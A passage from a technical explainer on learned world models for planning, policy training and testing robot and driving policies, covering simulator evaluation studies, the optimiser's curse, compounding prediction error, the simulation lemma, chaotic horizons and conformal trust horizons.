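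Fitting one bell curve can fail when there are two good options. If the car could pass the cyclist on either side, the elites form two clusters, and following their mean would steer the car into the bicycle. More rounds usually move the search to one side. Using the best plan sampled so far, instead of the mean, also avoids the problem.

A planner only needs the model to rank the best plan first. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, tests this directly. In one example, a simulated robot arm has to press a button, and five similar-looking action sequences earn actual rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. A model that predicted rewards of 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 for them, in that order, would choose the same sequence as a perfect model. Reka therefore also scores the error in the predicted rewards, to separate models that predict well from those whose errors happened to cancel.

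How a simulator responds to actions matters more than how realistic it looks. In *World-in-World*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared video generators by how well agents performed when using them to make decisions. Visual quality alone did not guarantee success, and further training on recordings with actions helped more than switching to a better video generator. Using more computation for each decision also improved results substantially.

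### Training a policy on simulated experience

Planning repeats its search at every step. A trained policy does the work in advance, so that choosing an action takes one pass through a network. To train one by reinforcement learning, the software encodes a recorded moment, lets the policy pick an action, has the dynamics model predict the next latent state and reward, and repeats. It then adjusts the policy so that actions with high predicted returns become more likely. DreamerV3 does this with rollouts of 15 steps, and a second network, the critic, estimates the value *v* of everything after the last step:

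$$\hat G=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\hat r_k+\gamma^H\,\hat v(z_H)$$

Here *H* is the horizon and *γ*, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. From time to time, the improved policy runs in the real environment to collect new recordings. The model trains on these too, because a better policy reaches situations that the old recordings lack.

Some projects leave out that last step. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) first fits a world model and a reward model to recordings, then holds both fixed while the policy trains, and finally runs the policy in the physics simulator that supplied the recordings. This final test is essential because a high score inside the learned model could reflect a good policy or a faulty model. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies in a learned video simulator and goes further by testing them on two real robot arms.

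People can also use a learned simulator to record demonstrations for a policy to imitate. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a model for each of several tasks, such as putting a mug on a plate or threading a rope through clips. A person then operated the simulated robot with a hand-held device while the model generated the video. The team trained four types of policy on 100 demonstrations each, either simulated or real, and compared their average task scores.

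Diffusion Policy scored 87.9% with simulated demonstrations and 90.3% with real ones, and ACT scored 76.2% and 73.6%. These differences are small, given that each real-world data point came from only ten trials. π0.5, a larger pretrained policy, scored 73.1% and 88.8%, which are hard to call "comparable", as the paper does. The simulator needed about 600 real episodes of undirected play per task to replace 100 demonstrations, although one person could record the episodes in about six hours. Training it is worthwhile when a laboratory wants many more than 100 demonstrations or also wants to use the model for testing.

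### Testing a finished policy

A closed-loop test starts from a real first frame. The policy chooses an action based on the frame, the world model generates the next frame, and this repeats until time runs out. A person or a vision-language model (an AI model that can answer questions about images) then decides whether the policy completed the task. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) points out that the same policy can take different actions in different world models, because its actions depend on the frames they generate. An early error in the video can therefore also change the policy's behaviour.

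The older way to test driving software is to replay a recorded drive. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports a talk by Wang Liang, an engineer at the Chinese robotaxi operator Baidu Apollo, on why this method fails. If new software changes lanes a second earlier than the recorded car did, real drivers would adjust, but the other cars in the recording keep to their old paths, which makes the test invalid. Baidu built its own world model, Apollo World, to simulate traffic that reacts to the software. It has a clear incentive to do so, because each new version of its software takes more than 700,000 km of road testing with a safety operator, according to the same report.

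### The Waymo World Model and Genie 4

Waymo announced its simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. The company further trained Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to produce LiDAR data as well as camera images, in the format of Waymo's sensors. Engineers can change what the simulated car does, rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users, or describe a change of weather or a whole scene in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. A version that needs less computing power can run longer scenes.

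With the Waymo World Model, engineers can change the car's actions in a recorded drive and test routes it never took. For example, they can test whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. Unlike a reconstruction based on Gaussian splatting, the model generates views that the original drive did not record. Engineers can also use text prompts to simulate events that the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant on the road.

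The announcement offers only demonstrations as evidence. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the company shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo could feasibly report the range error of generated LiDAR on roads where another of its cars had driven, or how often its software makes the same decision on generated data as on the original recording. The yielding example is harder to evaluate because the outcome depends on how the other driver would have responded, and realistic images do little to show that. There is no recording to compare with the elephant example.

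Genie 4 is a general-purpose simulator that people steer with text prompts and camera movements. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, states a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so the shorter one is the safer basis for planning a test.

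Google DeepMind also acknowledges that objects and details can drift, especially in longer sessions and after several complex prompts. Simulating interactions among several independent agents remains a research problem, and the model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. These last two limits would rule out a dependable test of the car and the cyclist at a particular junction. The page describes use in robotics as early exploration. In its example, a Gemini model writes a plan and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions, but testing a robot policy would require the simulator to respond to precise motor commands. Like Waymo's announcement, the page gives no accuracy figures.

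### Comparing simulated with real success

Robotics researchers have published more evidence, because a laboratory can run the same policy in the model and on a robot. *WorldGym* (2025) tested three robot policies in a learned video model, starting from real first frames. PaperNotes' summary of the paper gives results for 17 tasks with ten trials each. RT-1-X succeeded in 18.5% of real trials and 15.5% of simulated ones, Octo in 20.0% and 23.8%, and OpenVLA in 70.6% and 67.4%. The real and simulated rates differ by 3.3 points on average and rank the policies in the same order. But with 170 trials, a success rate near 20% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the real trials don't establish that Octo is better than RT-1-X. OpenVLA's lead is large enough to be reliable, and the model reproduced it.

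In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to robot movements. The team compared eight versions of a policy on a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored the eight-second simulated episodes. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were consistently lower than the real ones.

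The team then edited the first frames to add new backgrounds, distracting soft toys or unfamiliar objects, and recreated the edited scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that distractors would hurt performance the least and unfamiliar objects the most. It was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly.

Several groups have since used RoboArena, a public comparison of robot policies on real robots. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight of its policies for 30 seconds at a time from the original first frames. They had a vision-language model rate progress from 0 to 5, because a success-or-failure score would count against the policy whenever the video model made an object vanish from the gripper. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, the video company Runway tested its own model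 and used human graders instead. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used six policies from the same leaderboard. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared its model with a physics simulator instead of real robots.

| Source | Policies | Trials | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WorldGym* | 3 | 170 real trials per policy | 0.78, task by task |
| Gemini Robotics Team | 1, under several conditions | part of 1,600+ real trials | 0.86 across conditions |
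| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 4,186 simulated | 0.989 |
| Runway | 8 | 1,450 simulated | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 540 simulated | 0.983 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 | 300 starts per policy, run in both | 0.99 (physics simulator) |

These correlations are not directly comparable. The 0.78 measures agreement on individual tasks, while most of the higher figures compare averages over many tasks, where errors on single tasks partly cancel. Jeon and colleagues found that their correlation rose as they added trials. A wide range of ability among the policies also tends to raise the correlation. The policies in the *PrimeSim* test had success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%, and a simulator can separate such policies even if it could not distinguish two that differ by five points.

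Small numbers of real trials also make the comparison less precise. *PlayWorld* (2026), which reports a correlation of 0.88, used 20 real trials per policy, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used five per policy and task. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is 11 percentage points with 20 trials and 22 with five.

The test of six policies in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* was also easier than a closed-loop test. Its model received each policy's complete action sequence, so errors in the video could not affect the policy's choice of actions. The sequence can even reveal the outcome, for instance when a robot goes back for a second attempt after missing an object.

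Results on harder comparisons are much weaker. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models on simulated two-armed tasks. Across five policies, the best correlation for success rates was 0.597. The same model's correlation was 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. The models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average, so they would have been little help to an engineer deciding what to fix.

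### Why correct ranking is not correct prediction

Suppose four policies succeed in 80, 60, 40 and 20% of real trials, and in 95, 85, 80 and 70% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, so the rank correlation is 1, and the Pearson correlation is 0.99. Yet the simulated rates are too high by 15, 25, 40 and 50 points, or 32.5 on average. A company that required a success rate of at least 70% would approve all four policies based on the simulated rates, although only one meets the requirement in real trials.

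Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, analyse how this happens. Let *J* be a policy's real score, *Ĵ* its simulated score and *b* = *Ĵ* − *J* the simulator's bias for that policy. For two policies A and B,

$$(\hat J_A-\hat J_B)-(J_A-J_B)=b_A-b_B$$

The error in comparing two policies depends only on the difference between the simulator's biases for them. If a simulator overrates every policy by 30 points, the differences between policies are still correct. In the example above, the biases differ, so the simulated gap between the best two policies is 10 points instead of 20, but their order is still correct.

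NVIDIA's SimFoundry, which automatically builds conventional physics simulations, provides a real example. In a dish-stacking task, three policies succeeded in 100, 100 and 40% of real trials but in only 34, 64 and 0% of simulated ones. The ranking error, measured by mean maximum rank violation, was still zero, the best possible score. For each policy, this measure takes the largest real difference in success rate from any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences. The first two policies had the same real success rate, so the 30-point difference between them in simulation didn't affect the score.

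A learned simulator can also rank the best policy too low despite a high overall correlation. *PrimeSim* includes results for Wan2.2, a publicly released model, adapted to the same tasks. Its correlation with the physics simulator was 0.91, but it ranked the best policy behind the next two. The real success rates of the three policies were 85%, 82% and 79%, while the rates from Wan2.2 were 66.7%, 69.3% and 67.0%.

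Users could try to correct the simulated rates with a fitted straight line. In the four-policy example, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 2.5 and reduces the average error from 32.5 points to 2.3. But the steep slope also magnifies noise, turning a 4-point error in a simulated rate into a 10-point error in the corrected one. The correction also works only if the simulated rate for a new policy is biased in the same way as the rates for the old ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

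The direction of the bias also varies between simulators. The Veo-based one underestimated success rates, while Wang and colleagues' slightly overestimated them on three of four tasks. Training data probably explains why simulators overrate weak policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) explains that a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to show success even when a policy goes wrong, and reports that such models overrated weak policies the most. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes generated videos in which the robot failed to grasp an object but the task was completed anyway. The line fitted to its baseline model's results implies that a policy with a real success rate of 10% would have a simulated rate of about 18%, and one with a real rate of 90% would have a simulated rate of 91%. Training the model further on the outcomes of alternative actions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1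 points.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risks as separate things for a simulator to preserve. Searching for risks may not require accurate success rates. The Gemini Robotics Team searched edited scenes in simulation for dangerous behaviour and found, for example, that a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand, and that one told to close a laptop did so with scissors lying on it. The team then reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. A single real trial could confirm a failure seen in simulation, but if the simulation had shown no failures, that result would have been much harder to confirm.

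### How optimisation exploits model error

So far, the policies have come from outside the simulator. When a search uses the simulator to choose plans, the simulator's errors no longer average out, because the search is more likely to pick plans whose results the simulator overestimates.

Take 100 plans that are equally good in reality, and suppose the model's score for each is off by an independent random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the highest score. Its expected error is that of the largest of 100 draws from a bell curve,

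$$\mathbb E\big[\max_i e_i\big]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\cdot 100\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{99}\,dx\approx 2.5$$

where *φ* is the density of the bell curve and *Φ* the probability of a value below *x*. The chosen plan therefore looks about 2.5 better than it is, even though the model is unbiased on every single plan. With 10 plans the figure is 1.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse.

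Usually some plans really are better than others. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage over the average plan is real. With 10 candidates, the chosen plan looks 2.2 better than average but is 1.1 better. The corresponding figures are 3.5 and 1.8 with 100 candidates, and 4.6 and 2.3 with 1,000. This explains how Zhang and colleagues could find that more computation per decision improves results, even though it makes the predicted scores less trustworthy.

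The calculation assumes well-behaved errors. If the model is badly wrong in a small region, for instance because the cyclist drops out of the latent state when the car gets very close, a wider search is more likely to find that region and can give a worse result. Neighbouring plans tend to share such an error, so the cross-entropy method fits its bell curves to the overrated plans and draws the next 500 from the same region.

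Training a policy over thousands of updates also rewards actions that exploit the model's errors. The clearest example is Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, which survived almost indefinitely in the learned model, where the monsters never fired, but soon died in the real game.

Ariq and Ahmad measured the effect of selection on two standard tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, using a physics simulator in place of the real world. They trained 45 policies per task and used a learned model to pick the best one from random pools. On the walking task, the rank correlation was fairly high at 0.80, but the chosen policy's shortfall against the best in the pool rose from 0.047 to 0.083 (on a normalised scale) when the pool grew from 8 to 32 policies. On the running task, where the correlation was 0.96, the shortfall was negligible and shrank as the pool grew.

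They also trained ten policies per task for another 500 updates inside the frozen model. Real scores fell by an average of 22.4 on the running task, where the original policies had scored between 40 and 116, and by 28.5 on the walking task, where they had scored between 24 and 171. Surprisingly, the predicted scores did not rise on average, so an engineer watching for a suspicious jump in simulated performance would have missed the problem.

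### Short rollouts, ensembles and real trials

One remedy is to start each rollout from a recorded real state and stop after a few steps. This leaves little time for errors to accumulate or for the policy to steer into a region where the model is wrong. However, short rollouts miss late consequences. Overtaking the cyclist might take six seconds, so a one-second rollout ends before the oncoming lorry matters. The critic has to estimate those later consequences, and it learned from the same limited data. Short rollouts also start only from states that earlier drivers or policies reached. They are mostly unsuitable for testing, because one-second pieces can't show whether a robot completes a 30-second task.

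Another remedy is to train an ensemble, several models that differ in their random starting weights and often in their share of the data, and to penalise plans on which they disagree:

$$\text{score}(a)=\operatorname{mean}_m\hat G_m(a)-\beta\,\operatorname{sd}_m\hat G_m(a)$$

Here *m* runs over the models, sd is the standard deviation of their predictions and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five models score overtaking at 9, 8, 2, 9 and 7, and braking at 5, 5, 6, 5 and 4. Overtaking has the higher mean, 7 against 5, but one model predicts a near miss. With *β* = 2, overtaking scores 1.8 and braking 3.7, so the car brakes. With *β* = 1, both actions score 4.4. No formula gives the right value of *β*, which depends on how bad a mistake would be.

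An ensemble of five models takes about five times the computation of a single model. The penalty also discourages any unfamiliar action, including those that would work better than anything in the recordings. It catches an error only when the models' predictions differ. If the recordings contain no cyclist who swerves, all five models may predict that cyclists never swerve.

In Ariq and Ahmad's experiment, a penalty of this kind barely helped. It reduced the chosen policy's shortfall from 0.069 to 0.064 on the walking task but raised it from 0.0004 to 0.0026 on the running task. Real trials helped more. They used the model to decide which policies to compare, then corrected its scores with up to 64 episodes in the reference simulator. On the walking task, this cut the shortfall to 0.032 after 16 episodes and 0.018 after 64. The learned model was most useful when real trials were scarce. A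 tournament that used only the simulator episodes had a slightly larger shortfall after 16, at 0.036, but a smaller one after 64, at 0.012.

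## How prediction error grows with the length of the projection

A one-second rollout is usually more accurate than a six-second one, because each step starts from a state that already contains the errors of earlier steps. How fast the total error grows depends on how much error the model adds at each step and on whether the system magnifies or shrinks small differences between states.

### The error recursion

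Let *f* be a real system that involves no chance, and *f̂* the learned model of it. Suppose the model's prediction for the next step is off by at most *d*, whatever state it starts from. Suppose also that two states, given the same action, end up at most *L* times as far apart as they were before the step. After *k* steps, the rollout is at *ŝₖ*, the real system is at *sₖ*, and the distance between them is *eₖ*. Leaving out the actions, one more step gives

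$$e_{k+1}=\|\hat f(\hat s_k)-f(s_k)\|\le\|\hat f(\hat s_k)-f(\hat s_k)\|+\|f(\hat s_k)-f(s_k)\|\le d+L\,e_k$$

The first part is the new error that the model makes, and the second is the old error after the system has stretched or shrunk it. If the rollout starts from the correct state, the error is at most *d* after one step, *d* + *Ld* after two, and after *H* steps

$$e_H\le d\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=d\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}\quad(L\neq1),\qquad e_H\le Hd\quad(L=1)$$

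With *d* = 0.01 and *L* = 1.1, the bound is about 1.6 at 30 steps and 11.6 at 50. With *L* = 1, it is 0.3 at 30 steps and 0.5 at 50, and with *L* = 0.9 it never exceeds 0.1. Any error in the starting estimate adds to the bound after being multiplied by *L* to the power *H*, which is about 17 for 30 steps at *L* = 1.1.

When *L* is above 1, a better model extends the usable projection surprisingly little. If a user can tolerate an error of 1, a model with *d* = 0.01 and *L* = 1.1 stays within that limit for 25 steps. Halving *d* extends this to 31 steps.

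Friction tends to push *L* below 1, since two pendulums released from different heights both come to rest at the bottom. Contact tends to push it above 1, since a few millimetres can determine whether a gripper lifts a mug or knocks it over. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia et al., 2026) derives the same bound and describes values above 1 as the norm for contact-rich manipulation and chaotic systems. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) extends the bound to stochastic systems and shows that *L* can be the smaller of the model's expansion factor and the real system's.

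The bound is exact for some linear systems but usually too pessimistic, because it combines the largest one-step error with the largest expansion at every step. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) points out that it also assumes errors never cancel. If *L* = 1 and the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical total after 50 steps is 0.01 × √50, or about 0.07, while the bound is 0.5. Errors that all have the same sign can reach the bound, as with the battery twin that missed a little warming at every step.

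The formula can also underestimate the error in practice, because engineers measure *d* on recorded states and a rollout may reach states where the model is much less accurate. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that errors exploded in 16 of 18 test setups when the networks lacked layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the signals inside a network. Adding layer normalisation kept the predicted states at a sensible size and prevented the explosions.

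### The simulation lemma

Users often care less about the predicted state than about the value of a policy. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a bound for this in 2002, now known as the simulation lemma. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly, but its probabilities for the next state are off by at most *e* in total variation. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that model and reality give to any event. With a discount *g* per step, the error in the value *V* of any policy satisfies

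$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{g\,e}{(1-g)^2}$$

The square arises because an error at one step can affect all later rewards, which are worth at most 1/(1 − *g*), and a new error can occur at every step. For *g* = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100. An *e* of 0.001 gives a bound of 9.9, which is useful. But even a model that misplaces only 1% of the probability per step (*e* = 0.01) has a bound of 99, which is almost useless because it covers nearly the whole range.

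Part of the problem is the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, note that it counts a fresh error of *e* at every step, so that after 200 steps at *e* = 0.01 it has counted 200% of the probability as misplaced. They track the share on which model and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − *e*)ᵗ after *t* steps, and obtain

$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{1}{1-g}-\frac{1}{1-g(1-e)}$$

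This gives a bound of 9.0 for *e* = 0.001 and 49.7 for *e* = 0.01. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the bound, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. In a driving version of their case, a model that wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of a crash that ends all reward would value a perfectly safe drive at about 50 instead of 100.

The guarantee is even weaker for planning, because a policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the true optimal policy by up to twice the value error.

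Total variation is also a harsh measure for continuous states. A model that always places the cyclist one millimetre too far left has an *e* of 1, the worst possible, because its predictions never exactly match reality. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability has to move, so an error of one millimetre counts as one millimetre. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version of the lemma that replaces the worst-case error with the average over the recorded data, which requires an extra term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data.

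### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow exponentially on average, even though nothing is random. The largest Lyapunov exponent *λ* is the average rate of this growth. Two paths that start a tiny distance *δ₀* apart are roughly

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

apart after a time *t*, until the gap is about as large as the system's whole range of motion.

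*Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (Magri, Novoa and Özalp, 2026) explains how to measure the exponent *λ*. One runs a simulation until its statistics settle, then continues it alongside a slightly disturbed copy and plots the logarithm of the gap between them against time. The slope of the straight part of the plot is *λ*. For the Lorenz system, the standard three-equation example of chaos, averaging over ten disturbances gave 0.929, close to the 0.905 from a more elaborate calculation.

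Setting the gap equal to the largest tolerable error *ε* gives the useful horizon:

$$T=\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta_0}$$

Making the starting estimate ten times more accurate lengthens the horizon by ln(10)/*λ*, or about 2.3/*λ*, however accurate the estimate already was. In the Lorenz system, that is 2.5 time units. With a tolerance of 1, reducing the starting error from 0.001 to 0.0001 extends the horizon from 7.6 units to 10.2. Improving the model also extends the horizon only logarithmically. Where errors add up instead of growing exponentially, a tenfold smaller one-step error makes the horizon ten times as long.

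The cyclist's swerve limits prediction in a different way. Better sensors make it possible to predict a chaotic system a little further ahead, but they can't measure a decision that the cyclist has not yet made.

### Why statistics can remain predictable

Nearby paths in a chaotic system separate, but friction or other losses usually confine them to a bounded set of states called the attractor. In many such systems, the share of time spent in each part of the attractor does not depend on where the path started. The Lorenz system, for example, circles one of two regions and switches between them irregularly. A rough estimate of its starting state is not enough to predict which region it will occupy at time 100, but a long simulation shows how much time it spends in each. Climate projections can make sense decades beyond the range of weather forecasts for the same reason.

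To test such statistics, *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) ran each learned model of the Lorenz system from 500 starting states for 50 Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is 1/*λ*). It discarded the first five Lyapunov times of each run and compared the remaining 450,000 states, as one cloud of points, with those from an accurate solution. No predicted path would still have matched by then, but a good model should produce the same cloud.

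A model that predicts single steps accurately can still get the long-run statistics wrong. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that this can happen even when the errors in the model's equations of motion are small everywhere. Guaranteeing the right statistics also requires the model's Jacobian to be close to the true one. The Jacobian describes how small changes in the present state alter the motion, so it determines where nearby paths separate.

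The risk is greater with noisy recordings. In *Watch your neighbors* (2026), models eventually settled into their own long-run distribution. With ordinary training, this distribution moved further from the true one as the noise increased. Training methods that also compared neighbouring states or long-run statistics reduced this error. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) makes the long-run distribution itself the training target.

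A city could use reliable statistics to project how many collisions a new junction layout would cause per year, provided the model also captures how the layout changes those statistics. The same statistics are of little help in deciding whether a car should overtake a particular cyclist at a given moment.

### Estimating how far to trust a model

Some older simplified models of physical systems had a proven horizon, a length of time over which their error was guaranteed to stay within bounds. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) puts this horizon at tens of seconds and notes that the longer horizons of learned models are measured in experiments rather than proven. Several methods now try to estimate a learned model's trust horizon, the number of steps for which its error stays within a given tolerance.

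Split conformal calibration uses a model's errors on held-out data to set a limit for its next error. Suppose engineers set aside 99 recorded encounters with cyclists, run a three-second rollout for each, and sort the position errors. The 90th smallest is, say, 1.4 m. If a new encounter comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it ranks among the 90 smallest and is therefore at most 1.4 m.

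This works for any model and any distribution of errors, provided the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. The 90% is an average over encounters, so the limit could hold 97% of the time on dry roads but only 60% on wet ones.

Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, calibrates a whole curve of errors. In each audit, Wang measures a model's typical one-step error and its expansion rate *λ*, then computes the curve from the error recursion with *L* = exp(*λ*). The predicted horizon is the last step at which the curve is within tolerance. For each calibration audit, Wang finds the smallest factor, at least 1, that scales the curve enough to make the predicted horizon no longer than the one measured in real rollouts. The 90th percentile of these factors is the safety margin for new audits.

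In 50 audits, the certified horizon was never too long. If the audits were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, because a method that fails that often would pass all 50 with probability 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The median certified horizon was 67% of the measured one, which is cautious but not useless. However, every calibration factor was exactly 1, so the calibration changed nothing and the recursion was already cautious enough. The horizons were also only one to eight steps long.

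Across ten models, Wang found no detectable link between the certified horizon and the horizon at which a planner did best, although the first trained model had suggested the two would match, as Wang had hoped. Replacing the actions with zeros left the one-step error unchanged, so the model was barely using them. A model can therefore be certified as accurate on recorded sequences even if its projections can't distinguish braking from overtaking.

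#### Certificates based on symmetry

The same paper uses symmetry to extend a certificate to new situations. If the model and the real system share a rotational symmetry, the error is identical in every orientation, so a certificate measured in one orientation holds in all of them. The proof assumes that the symmetry is exact in the encoder, the dynamics model and the real dynamics, and that rotation leaves distances between latent states unchanged. On a table, gravity restricts the symmetry to rotations about the vertical axis.

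In a 3D test, three models with built-in symmetry had no violations after calibration in a single direction. An ordinary model had violations in 40% of cases, and in 11% even after calibration in four directions. On a symmetrical 2D task, ordinary models did as well as the symmetric ones. Built-in symmetry makes the error equal across orientations, but not necessarily small.

In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) estimates *λ* from the learned model and uses it to decide when to take the next measurement. The test system, Lorenz-96, has 40 identical variables in a ring, so shifting everything along the ring changes nothing. A network with this symmetry built in recovered the exponents accurately. An ordinary network trained on the same data overestimated the largest exponent by a factor of about 3.4, so its estimated horizons were far too short. Under a fixed budget of measurements, the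 schedule based on the ordinary network used up its measurements too early. The forecast exceeded its error limit 63% of the time with this schedule and 10% with the symmetric network's schedule, although both used the same forecasting model. Recalibrating the ordinary network on extra data removed the difference. A real junction with a van parked on one side does not have this exact symmetry.

#### Calibration under a new policy

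Exchangeability fails as soon as a new policy chooses different actions, and people usually make projections to evaluate such policies. Mittal and Gupta (2026) demonstrated this failure in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* with a fixed world model and 192 one-step transitions from a real robot arm. They calibrated the model's 90% prediction sets on a sample that favoured small movements and tested them on one that favoured large movements. The sets contained the true outcome only 55.0% of the time.

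Weighting each calibration case by how much more common it is under the new policy raised coverage to 90.9%, but reduced the 500 calibration cases to the equivalent of 73. Weighting can't help with actions that are missing from the calibration data. For whole rollouts, the weights multiply from step to step, which can quickly leave only a handful of cases with much influence on the result.

#### Uncertainty that grows with the horizon

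Pretraining can also encourage a model to make less confident predictions about the distant future. *Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan, Gan and Zhan, 2026) trains an ensemble on videos without action labels to predict frames at randomly chosen horizons. An added loss term encourages the variance of the predictions to grow with the horizon. After further training on control tasks, the models outperformed earlier methods on three sets of simulated robot benchmarks.

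The method assumes that uncertainty increases with time, which is sensible for most video but wrong for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Better control is only indirect evidence that the variances are the right size, so users who need a stated error limit would still have to calibrate the variances on held-out rollouts.

*Intercepting the Future* (2026) applies a simpler rule while a robot is running. The method samples several futures and stops the rollout when their spread crosses a threshold or after ten steps, whichever comes first. Rollouts therefore run longer during steady motion than after a collision. A small spread does not guarantee an accurate projection, because the samples, like the members of an ensemble, can all share the same error.

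### Training on longer rollouts

In one-step training, the model always receives a recorded state as input, but in a rollout it works from its own imperfect output. Multi-step training reduces this mismatch by running the model for several steps from a recorded state, comparing the results with the recording, and adjusting the network to reduce errors at later steps as well as the first. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the remedies for compounding error and concludes that none eliminates it.

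Li and colleagues tested how much the training horizon affects prediction error. They trained an existing model, which processes the actions in sequence, once on horizons of up to three steps and once on horizons of up to 100. They also built a direct predictor, which compresses the whole action sequence into one list of numbers and predicts the final state in a single pass. The table gives the mean squared error for a simulated walking humanoid, with the variables rescaled to comparable units.

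| Steps ahead | Sequential model, trained up to 3 steps | Sequential model, trained up to 100 steps | Direct predictor, trained up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.345 | 0.270 |
| 16 | 0.432 | 0.258 | 0.239 |
| 100 | 0.776 | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.888 | 0.348 | 0.323 |

Training the sequential model over a longer horizon cut its error at 100 steps by 61% but made its one-step error two and a half times as large. This helps long projections but hurts a planner that corrects itself with new observations after every step. The direct predictor was only slightly better than the retrained sequential model, so most of the gain came from the longer training horizon. Matching the training horizon to the intended use seems to matter, since direct predictors trained on up to 50 steps deteriorated sharply beyond 50, while those trained on up to 100 remained stable to 200.

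Training a sequential model on long rollouts takes more memory, and the gradient has to pass back through every step. It can vanish or explode for much the same reason that prediction errors shrink or grow as the model steps forward. The direct predictor avoids these problems, but it has to learn a more complicated relation. Because it predicts each time point separately, its predicted states may not form a consistent path. Li and colleagues measured only prediction error, not whether the models led to better control.

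The value of multi-step training also depends on what the sensors capture. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed linear systems in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*. When the model observes the full state, one-step training makes the best use of limited data, because a multi-step loss adds the noise of several steps and a direct multi-step predictor has more parameters to fit. When part of the state is hidden, the direct predictor has the smallest error given unlimited data. In one of their examples, the model receives only a noisy reading of one of two variables. Disturbances in the real system eventually fade by 10% per step, but the one-step model learns a rate of only 1%, so it predicts that they last far too long. A driving model that has to infer velocities and hidden road users is closer to the hidden-state case.

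Multi-step training can distort the dynamics as well. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* tested models on a system that conserves two quantities. In projections twice as long as the training horizon, the models trained on rollouts lost about 15% of one quantity and 10% of the other, as if the system had friction. In a chaotic system, training on squared error far ahead also pushes predictions toward the average state, because no model can match the individual path that far out.

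Varying the length of training rollouts can avoid targets too far ahead for the model to predict. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) ends each rollout when the model's estimated epistemic uncertainty becomes too high, so rollouts lengthen as the model improves. This saves computation but depends on the uncertainty estimate. If the estimate is too low, the rollout continues even though the predictions are wrong. An estimate that is too high ends the rollout early, so the model gets less training in those situations.

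## Testing whether a model has learned the real dynamics

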